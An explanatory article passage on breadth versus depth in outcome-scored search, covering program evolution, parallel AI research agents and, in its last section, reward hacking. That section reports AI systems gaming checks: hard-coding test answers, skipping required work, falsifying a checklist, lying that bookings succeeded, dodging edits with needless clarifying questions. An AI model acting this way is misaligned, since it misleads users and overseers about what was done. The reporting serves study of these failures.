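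The same pattern held when the limit was the number of programs. With 50 programs for each of ten optimization problems, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Pure breadth did less well in machine-learning competitions. With 24 hours per competition, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of ten, while conditioned sampling did so on six. Both simple methods had the same time and hardware, so earlier working programs probably helped the model there.

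On the uncertainty inequality, one of the mathematical problems, reformulating the problem helped far more than changing the search. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The old formulation excluded the functions that achieve this bound, so neither more candidates nor more rounds could have found it.

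### When the score is noisy

Gideoni and colleagues also ran searches with noisy scores. The candidates were *scaffolds*, programs that make several calls to a language model and combine the replies, here to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Each call can give a different answer, so the same scaffold can get a different score each time it is tested. To limit costs, the searches tested each scaffold only three times on the 2024 questions and kept the one with the highest average.

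The winning scaffolds then lost more than ten percentage points on the 2025 questions. Majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used, lost only about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the extra loss came from choosing scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Every scaffold found by search did worse on the new questions than the majority vote it was meant to improve on.

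Testing the winners ten times also removed the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. In a single test of each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. More rounds couldn't help much while each round selected scaffolds mostly for lucky scores.

Better measurement did help. Gideoni and colleagues tested every scaffold briefly, then retested only the best fifth more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. The retest adds a second round of measurement, but it doesn't require the model to write anything new.

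### More runs or longer runs?

Breadth can also mean running many separate searches. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. Each iteration adds one program to one run, and the runs do not share results. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of run count up to 40 and run length up to 200 iterations.

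The best split between the number of runs and their length depended on the system, the task and the budget. On PRISM, a task about scheduling work for language models, with a budget of about 800 programs, the system EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while the system OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. But the split mattered little here, since even going from one full-length run to 40 raised EvoX's score only from 26.254 to 26.256.

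The choice between more runs and longer runs mattered more on Cloudcast, a task about finding cheap ways to send data between cloud providers. With about 800 programs to divide among runs, all three systems did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 iterations each. None of them could replace most of those iterations with more runs without getting worse results.

The number of runs also changed which system looked best on Cloudcast. EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run, 1.19 (in thousandths), but the highest score for the best of 40, 1.82. AdaEvolve had the highest single-run average, 1.50, but its best of 40 reached only 1.59. EvoX's scores evidently varied more between runs, which helped more than a high average when there were 40 attempts. Oved and colleagues found other changes of ranking too, including on a scheduling task where a flaw in the evaluator inflated some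 scores. They conclude that predicting the best split without first testing many is still an open problem.

*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) directly compares restarts with continued evolution. The programs fit linear relationships to data by least squares, the standard method, and are scored mainly on speed. Each setup generated a total of 200 programs, either in one long ShinkaEvolve run, in two, five or ten shorter runs, or as independent samples.

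On one task, the single long run produced a program 1.15 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples and 1.23 times as fast as the best from two runs of 100. Oddly, the two shorter runs did worse than independent sampling, though luck in individual runs may account for much of that. On the other task, the long run beat independent sampling by a factor of 1.16, but changing the number of restarts made little difference. So 200 programs in a single round came within about 16% of the best evolutionary result on both tasks. The long run had fewer than 200 successive rounds, because the system could work on up to 12 proposals at once.

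Program timings are noisy, especially when several programs run on the same machine. Pirazzini and Lange therefore timed the winners of separate runs again on new problems before choosing among them, and their ranking changed more than once. The information the model started with mattered even more. When they gave it a basic starting program and little context, 200 independent samples brought no improvement.

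Xing and colleagues tried a compromise between one run and many. They started ten runs and used a bandit algorithm to assign each further call to a run based on the scores so far. On the triangle task, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 0.678 to as much as 0.874, while assigning the calls at random gave 0.715. The standard error of the top figure was 0.17, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method also needs a result before each new call, so it is unsuitable for slow outcomes unless the operator assigns calls in large batches.

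### Longer reasoning and voting on single questions

The choice between breadth and depth also arises when a language model answers a single question. The model can reason for longer before it answers, which adds computation but no rounds of feedback, or it can answer many times and take a vote.

Longer reasoning has diminishing returns. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. Each doubling of that number added about the same number of percentage points to the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Words associated with checking and correcting earlier steps were about twice as frequent in the longer answers. Longer reasoning helped less on questions that mainly tested knowledge.

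Voting has a different limit. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over a thousand answers will almost always return the wrong one, although about 300 are right. More votes only make that result more consistent. If an evaluator can check the answers, as in program search, one right answer among the thousand is enough.

Voting can still beat a more elaborate procedure, as it did against the searched scaffolds. But it can also fail completely on questions that need a long chain of dependent steps. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that even enormous numbers of shorter chains may not be enough for such questions.

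*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated revision with independent answers. Each method had 60 attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so the results did not depend on choosing the right answer from among the attempts. A single model revising its own work did not consistently solve more problems than independent attempts did.

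Across 27 combinations of methods, models and problem sets, 53.8% of the sequences of revisions had settled into a small set of similar answers within the first four steps. One method kept 12 answers at a time and based each new answer on several old ones. It got stuck fastest, in 61% to 89% of cases, so adding breadth to each step did not by itself preserve variety.

Switching at random among three models reduced the share that got stuck early by 21 percentage points on average. The mixed sequences also solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent answers, even though two of the three models were weaker than the main one. But switching sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, so simple mixtures did not improve the final answer. Rance and colleagues then adjusted how often they used the weaker models, which raised final accuracy by about two percentage points on two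 sets of problems.

The stuck sequences resemble the narrow program searches that kept editing a poor optimizer. In both, the model's earlier work stays in the prompt and makes a different approach less likely. An evaluator can reject bad edits but can't make the model propose a new idea.

### How the generator changes the answer

Differences in how often the generator proposes an approach that could succeed explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. If one attempt in 50 uses such an approach, 150 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the operator can spend the rest of the budget refining it. If only one attempt in 10,000 does, 512 attempts have about a 5% chance of including one, and no split of that budget between breadth and depth helps much unless earlier results point the model in the right direction.

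The triangle task shows how much a stronger model can change the results. The best of 512 independent programs from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.339 on average. Gideoni and colleagues used Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a single round of independent samples reached about 0.91 on the same scale. The budgets differed, so comparing these scores doesn't give the exact effect of the model. Conditioned sampling with Gemini reached about 1.0, so rounds still helped, but there was much less left to gain. On the distance task, independent sampling with Gemini tied with ShinkaEvolve and slightly beat AlphaEvolve.

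Weaker models do not always benefit from extra rounds. On circle packing, Xing and colleagues found no reliable benefit for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.843 with a single round, and no other split between breadth and depth scored higher. Later rounds can improve only on what the model can write. A model may therefore gain most from depth when it can refine a program but cannot write an excellent one immediately.

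Prompts have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as the name of a suitable optimization package. Gideoni and colleagues found that the system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. An operator limited to a few rounds may therefore gain more from giving the model better advice than from running more trials.

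The tasks also differ in how much improvement has to happen in sequence. Circle packing mostly needs one good idea, and then a numerical optimizer can finish the solution. The triangle task needs a valid program first and then several refinements. On Cloudcast, long runs scored better under all three systems.

Program search may make breadth look better than it would be in business or medicine, because a single program can contain a deep search of its own. A successful program for the triangle task starts an optimizer from 100 different arrangements of points, and the optimizer improves each one through a series of small steps. This all happens within one trial, since the program can calculate the triangles' areas itself. An advertisement's sales have to be measured with real customers, so if each small improvement depends on how customers responded to the last one, the operator needs a separate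 round for each improvement, whereas the optimizer could take a step in a fraction of a second.

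## Can many AI researchers working at once replace time?

Research is also a search scored by outcomes. Its trials are experiments, and its generator is whoever decides which experiments to run. A company that can run one AI researcher can run thousands of copies at once. Each copy can take many steps and run several experiments before it reports anything, unlike a single model call in a program search. Adding copies therefore adds parallel lines of work, each of which can involve several steps in sequence.

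### The price of adding researchers

Economists often describe the benefit of extra researchers with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by m multiplies the speed of progress by

m^λ.

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers take half the time. If λ is 0.4, they work only 1.32 times as fast.

| Researchers multiplied by | Speed if λ = 1 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Speed if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
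| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 251 |

With λ = 0.4, 50 times as many researchers make about as much progress as the original number working five times as fast. Matching a 50-fold increase in speed would take nearly 18,000 times as many researchers.

One reason for a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Gabrovski's *Coordination frictions and economic growth* models firms that choose among scarce projects without coordinating, so several firms make the same innovation while other projects go undone. Suppose there are 1,000 promising projects and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers would cover about 632 of them, and 5,000 would cover about 993. Beyond that, extra researchers add almost nothing until someone's results suggest new projects.

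The value of 0.4 has little empirical support. One participant in the debate over automated AI research introduced it as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Copies of an AI model may also coordinate better than human programmers, or duplicate more of one another's work, so a figure for human teams is only a rough guide.

### A ceiling on useful headcount

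If the exponent λ is constant, enough researchers could achieve any speed. Even with λ = 0.4, a million times as many researchers would finish a decade's work in about two weeks. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

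Trammell proposes that either the supply of researchers and equipment or *parallelization technology* limits research at any moment, whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology means the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of a factory would be one example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. If today's tools can make use of only 10,000 researchers, another 990,000 would contribute nothing until the tools improve.

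This matters for predictions of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. In the simplest model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell accepts that the evidence is informative but thinks it leaves out how fast parallelization technology improves. There are three cases:

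- It improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers. The usual prediction then stands.
- It improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once without making it keep accelerating.

The first of the two bottlenecks Trammell names is the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. A company also can't skip the sequence by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

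The second bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million useful plans, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also share biases, as the similarity of model outputs suggests. A hundred Einsteins, Trammell writes, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. (Trammell thinks that developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.)

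Researchers have barely studied how much these limits matter in practice. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Without a fixed period, the growing difficulty of problems as research advances would look like a failure of parallel work. *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell's accompanying paper, adds a historical test that checks whether past improvements to NanoGPT training work independently of one another. If they do, people could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order.

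### Faster researchers as well as more of them

Even if only so many AI researchers can be useful at once, they could still speed up research by thinking faster than people and making better decisions. One thought experiment argues for this by first imagining a company slower than a normal AI company. The slower company has a week instead of a year, a fifth as many researchers, nobody better than today's median, and the same total computing power. It would presumably achieve much less. The thought experiment includes a guess that the normal company could match its progress in a tenth of a year or less.

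Now go the other way, to an automated company with 50 times as much thinking time as the normal one, 50 times as many researchers, and only world-class ability. If the step from slow to normal speeds up progress at least tenfold, the step from normal to automated should do about as much, and the author's best guess is a factor of 20. A harsh λ doesn't undermine this argument. At λ = 0.4, the extra workers count for a factor of five, but the extra speed is a separate factor of 50. (Multiplying the two gives about 250. The guess is much lower, presumably because the automated company has no extra computing power for its experiments.)

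Critics reply that the slow company would fail because it hadn't adapted to its limits. It would have 625,000 high-end chips per researcher but no time for an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. An industry that had always worked under such limits would have developed shorter, more parallel runs and automated many of the choices that people make now. Its companies would still be slower than today's, but perhaps not by much. If slowing down caused only a small loss, the gain from speeding up would be small too. Defenders point out that AI research has already adapted to a more than ten-millionfold increase in computing power since 2012. But it had over a decade to adapt. The criticism weakens the estimate of 20 more than it weakens the distinction between speed and headcount.

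A related objection uses *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. When a tenth of the job stays the same, the total speed-up can never exceed ten. The shopping trip by horse and car follows this rule.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on why part of the job stays slow. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, divided as in the first row below.

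| Researchers | Work that many can share | Thinking that has to happen in order | Waiting for outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human team | 60 weeks | 30 weeks | 10 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Unlimited copies at human speed | almost none | 30 weeks | 10 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Unlimited copies, 50 times as fast | almost none | 0.6 weeks | 10 weeks | 10.6 weeks |

Faster thinking removes most of what extra copies can't, but the ten weeks of waiting remain.

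Amdahl's law also applies when AI is bad at part of the job. Thousands of fast AI researchers who choose poor experiments may be worth very little, so people would still have to choose the experiments at their own pace. This objection is strong for partial automation, but it doesn't apply to the thought experiment, which assumes AI that is better than the best people at every part of research. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds both points into an economic model. In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

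AI safety research may require a lot of sequential thinking. Suppose it needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year projects, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take one person 25 years. Adding people speeds up the 900, but the research as a whole still takes at least 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is disastrous because it leaves only 24 years, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. The numbers are only illustrative. The argument is that many people can observe existing models at the same time, while a new theory may need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, or even a new generation that grows up with the old concepts and sees what is wrong with them.

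AI researchers who think 50 times as fast could do 25 years of sequential thinking in six months. This is less reassuring for safety research, because people would have to trust the AI's work on the theory meant to make the AI trustworthy before they had that theory.

### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The largest demonstration of parallel research so far is in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents shared the writing equally, a single agent working at the same rate would have needed about a century to write as much.

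But this was not one round of 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI describes several stages:

1. Separate groups of agents worked on different versions of several famous problems, and some tried easier ones.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours.
3. The researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from.
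4. Different groups explored different approaches. The researchers then used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on.
5. One group that had received these insights found the proof.

The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the researchers switched them to a better-trained version of the model during the run. Four days was enough time for many steps in sequence, because no step had to wait for an outside result.

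Some of the sequential work had also happened before the 88 hours began. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had extended an earlier research program by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on fluids driven by a rough force, to smooth forces for related equations. OpenAI says that rumors of a solution prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. Even a rumor can save time by indicating which problem can now be solved.

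Nobody ran the same search for longer with only a hundred agents, so how much the other 9,900 helped is unknown. Smaller groups have also achieved a lot. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August 2026 a Claude model with about 60 subordinate agents and more than 600 initial ideas proved that over 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them, up from a previous best of about 42%. That run produced about 31 million tokens of mathematics, roughly 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total.

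Checking can become the new source of delay. Converting the Navier–Stokes agents' proof into a form that a computer could verify took only another 17 hours. But when Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on five areas of optimization theory and physical science, the agents produced work in a few weeks that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

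### What happens as the number of agents grows

Controlled experiments give a better idea of λ. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours. The agents chose their own tasks, announced them to the others, and merged finished work into a shared version. On average, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5%, and 128 passed 28.8%. On the document converter pandoc, going from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the pass rate from 50.9% to 55.1%.

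In the pandoc runs, a group of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, while a group of eight first reached that level at the 90-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. Because the checkpoints were half an hour apart, the real speed-up could have been as low as twofold (a λ of 0.25) or well above threefold.

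Building software to match an existing program is only partly research. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI researchers on 30 past machine-learning competitions, in which a single experiment can take hours. Each AI researcher had its own GPU. The score was the average percentage of human competitors that the system would have beaten. In the main version, every AI researcher could build on any earlier result. In another version, eight AI researchers started each attempt from scratch, and the system kept the best solution.

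| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, building on earlier results | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8, starting from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 4, building on shared results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, building on shared results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Running eight separate workers without feedback was very effective at first. In three hours, they achieved nearly as much as one worker did in 24. But they needed 24 hours to match what one worker did in 72, so the speed-up fell from almost eightfold to about threefold. They barely improved after the first 24 hours.

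Sharing results changed this. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the shared searches with N workers and t hours:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

By this formula, eight workers need about 4.3 hours to match 72 hours of work by one, a speed-up of about 17. The speed-up is probably greater than eight because a single worker gets stuck on one approach, while several workers explore others. But after the first day, four workers did as well as eight. The quality of the score mattered as much as the number of workers. When the workers evaluated their own solutions instead of using a fixed hidden test, eight of them scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one worker with the hidden test.

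In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on a task of classifying the nodes of a network. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes and worked for six hours each, also 12 hours in total, scored about five points higher. The table converts these comparisons into values of λ. It also includes a narrower measurement from *AutoScientists* (2026), where using four GPUs instead of one cut the average time per experiment by a factor of 2.18.

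| Comparison | Increase in agents or GPUs | Speed-up | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, rebuilding pandoc | 16 times | about 3 | about 0.4 |
| *AutoScientists*, time per experiment | 4 times | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, separate workers | 8 times | about 3 | about 0.5 |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, shared results | 8 times | about 17 | about 1.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, two agents | 2 times | more than 2 | above 1 |

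These values depend on the performance level and number of agents chosen for the comparison, so no single exponent describes research. Values above 1 also reflect how poorly a lone agent uses extra time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made smaller edits and reasoned less as their record of past attempts grew. On a programming contest problem, agents that had stopped improving each made 30 more proposals. Those that kept their history improved by 1.4% to 1.9%, while those that restarted with only the best solution so far improved by 4.5% to 9.2%, at little more than half the cost.

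### Coordination in practice

Some direct evidence supports the ceiling that Trammell describes. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64. Adding more separate agents also had limited benefit, since the best of 50 already achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100.

Splitting the same 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On the network task, one agent averaged 52.1, with a standard deviation of 11.8 between runs, and a team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 separate agents should score about 82 (52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8), and the best of ten teams about 92 (79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5). Sharing notes raises the average, and running several teams preserves a chance of an unusually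 good result. Appointing one agent as a manager to assign the work made teams perform worse.

Shared notes don't always prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents chose the same next change to a program because neither could see what the other was about to try. One then posted a note to claim that line of work, but they overlapped again. Assigning different roles may help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles wrote programs that ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those of agents that only shared results. These improvements in parallelization technology raised the useful number of agents without a better model.

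Nobody seems to have run Trammell's NanoGPT experiment in full. Prime Intellect ran agents on NanoGPT training for up to eight days, but compared 18 models, not different numbers of agents. Tan and colleagues came closer with a similar task, improving a five-minute training run. For the same total spending, four separate agents did no better on average than one, but they would have finished in about a quarter of the time if all the agents worked at the same pace.

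Parallel work can also speed up physical experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several AI agents each had their own robot and tested their own idea for improving its control program. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that usually succeeded. The agents copied and merged one another's successful changes, so the extra robots also gave every agent more results to build on in its next attempt.

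## Do broad and deep searches exploit a flawed score differently?

Agents that copy one another's best results will also copy any that exploit a flaw in the test. A broad round may happen to include a rare candidate that scores well through such a flaw. Repeated rounds may instead start from a weak exploit and build on it because it scores well. If the operator also trains the generator on the winners, the generator can learn to produce the exploit routinely.

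A larger round is more likely to include a rare exploit, just as it is more likely to include a rare success. If the exploit's inflated score is higher than every legitimate candidate's score, the search returns the exploit, however good the legitimate candidates are.

If an exploit needs several changes and each one raises the score a little, deep search has an advantage because repeated rounds can add the changes one at a time. HIV often develops drug resistance this way.

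### One transaction out of a hundred

Adding runs can give a search more chances to exploit a flawed evaluator, as the scheduling task from the tests of repeated evolutionary runs shows. Each program had to order 100 transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished quickly. The evaluator checked that the order contained no repeats but not that it included every transaction. In two of 40 runs of the AdaEvolve system, Oved and colleagues found programs that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. The top score was 21,277, about four times any earlier result. The best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

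A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding this exploit, and three runs would have had about a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues count this in favor of making many runs, because the extra runs exposed a flaw in the benchmark, but that benefit depends on someone inspecting the winner.

Breadth was not the whole cause, because each run was itself a search of 200 iterations. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same runs with a pool of 8,000 programs that the model wrote independently. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the pool's best, but removing the exploits reduced the ratio to 1.02. The ratio for EvoX, which had scheduled every transaction, stayed the same, so the pool's best score evidently came from a program that used no exploit. One very broad round had missed an exploit that a few searches with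 feedback found early.

Selection then spread the exploit. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates scored at its level. This makes a deep search harder to repair than a broad one. Candidates in a single round are written independently, so the operator can discard those that use the exploit and take the best of the rest. In three of the evolutionary runs, all the high-scoring programs on record used the exploit, and Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs.

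Whether the winning programs were exploits depended on both the generator and the evaluator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the generator, all 118 winning programs that the researchers checked scheduled every transaction. On circle packing and the triangle task, where the evaluators check the output themselves, none of the 120 winners was an exploit.

### Does exploitation grow with more steps?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as users would need to. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

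In one search for a C compiler, an agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search ranked it higher than the compiler. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together.

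An earlier study by the same group tracked this over time on 43 tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics chips. The agent saw only each program's speed in isolation, and the researchers separately measured whether the program sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with a gain in isolation but none in full training rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after a hundred. Some of these gains may have been real, because a faster component makes no measurable difference to training if it accounts for little of the total time. More steps also meant more candidates, so the study doesn't show how much of the rise came from depth and how much from the larger budget.

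The pattern was less regular in the main SpecBench experiments. More steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst cases often became worse. But the typical gap stayed fairly flat with a method that always kept the best program so far.

A long search can also lose legitimate progress to a late exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. The winner at iteration 1264 was an exploit, so the researchers instead reported a program from iteration 1073, which the search had already discarded.

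An operator can reduce this risk by checking candidates before they shape the next round. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having a second agent read each program that passes evaluation and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. A one-round search needs this check only on its top scorers, but a deep search needs it throughout, because it may otherwise refine an exploit for hundreds of rounds before a final check catches it.

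### Feedback without training

Two experiments from 2024 showed that feedback can lead a model to exploit a score even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and this cycle repeated five times. Three human readers per essay graded every version by the same rubric without seeing the earlier ones.

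With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also large when author and judge saw the same amount of history, but not statistically significant when they saw different amounts. The shared history therefore seems to have caused much of the problem. GPT-4 showed less of it, and its human ratings were rising again by the end. (Pan and colleagues also describe a study from the same year by another team, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging and they became more toxic.)

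*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) directly compared feedback with independent attempts. The researchers gave a model a checklist of research work that it could not finish. It could get a high reward only by editing the checklist to look complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when the researchers showed it the low reward it had received, asked it to reflect and let it try again.

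None of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, which suggests a true rate below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model would need at least 67 independent attempts to reach a 2% chance of success, but the researchers typically allowed only five or ten per run. Stronger models exploited the task much more often with feedback, in up to 97% of runs. The task offered no honest way to succeed, so these rates don't predict what a model would do when honest work could also succeed.

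### Feedback that changes the model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when feedback also changes the model's weights in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in repeated rounds. In each round, it talked to simulated users and learned from the good and bad ratings it received. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the settings at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users' drug use or telling them that a failed flight booking had succeeded, and this behavior became more extreme as training continued.

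In simulated therapy conversations, the model also learned to encourage harmful behavior in the users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of users, and to treat the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect this. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. The users were language models that the researchers had instructed to give exploitable ratings, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

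Composer, the coding model that Cursor updates every few hours, provides an example from a real product. The model has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. The model needn't have planned this. If training makes every ordinary failure less likely and leaves invalid calls alone, invalid calls become more likely by default. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting invalid calls as failures.

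In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This exploit was harder to recognize because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

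Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploitation a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each exploit becomes in effect a bug report. This argument is convincing for failures that users notice and that reach the company. But Composer's users also encountered broken tool calls, and the data pipeline discarded exactly those examples, so training couldn't correct the problem until Cursor changed what it counted. Users also can't report damage within an hour if it only appears months later.

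In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how real users respond to a chatbot trained to please them. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions to train versions of the chatbot, giving the predictions a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

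| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. Real users did not prevent this, and they gave that version the most hearts overall. Hearts rose by 28%, but the extra goodbyes would have added only about 2% if they had attracted hearts at the old doubled rate. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which some users may really have preferred.

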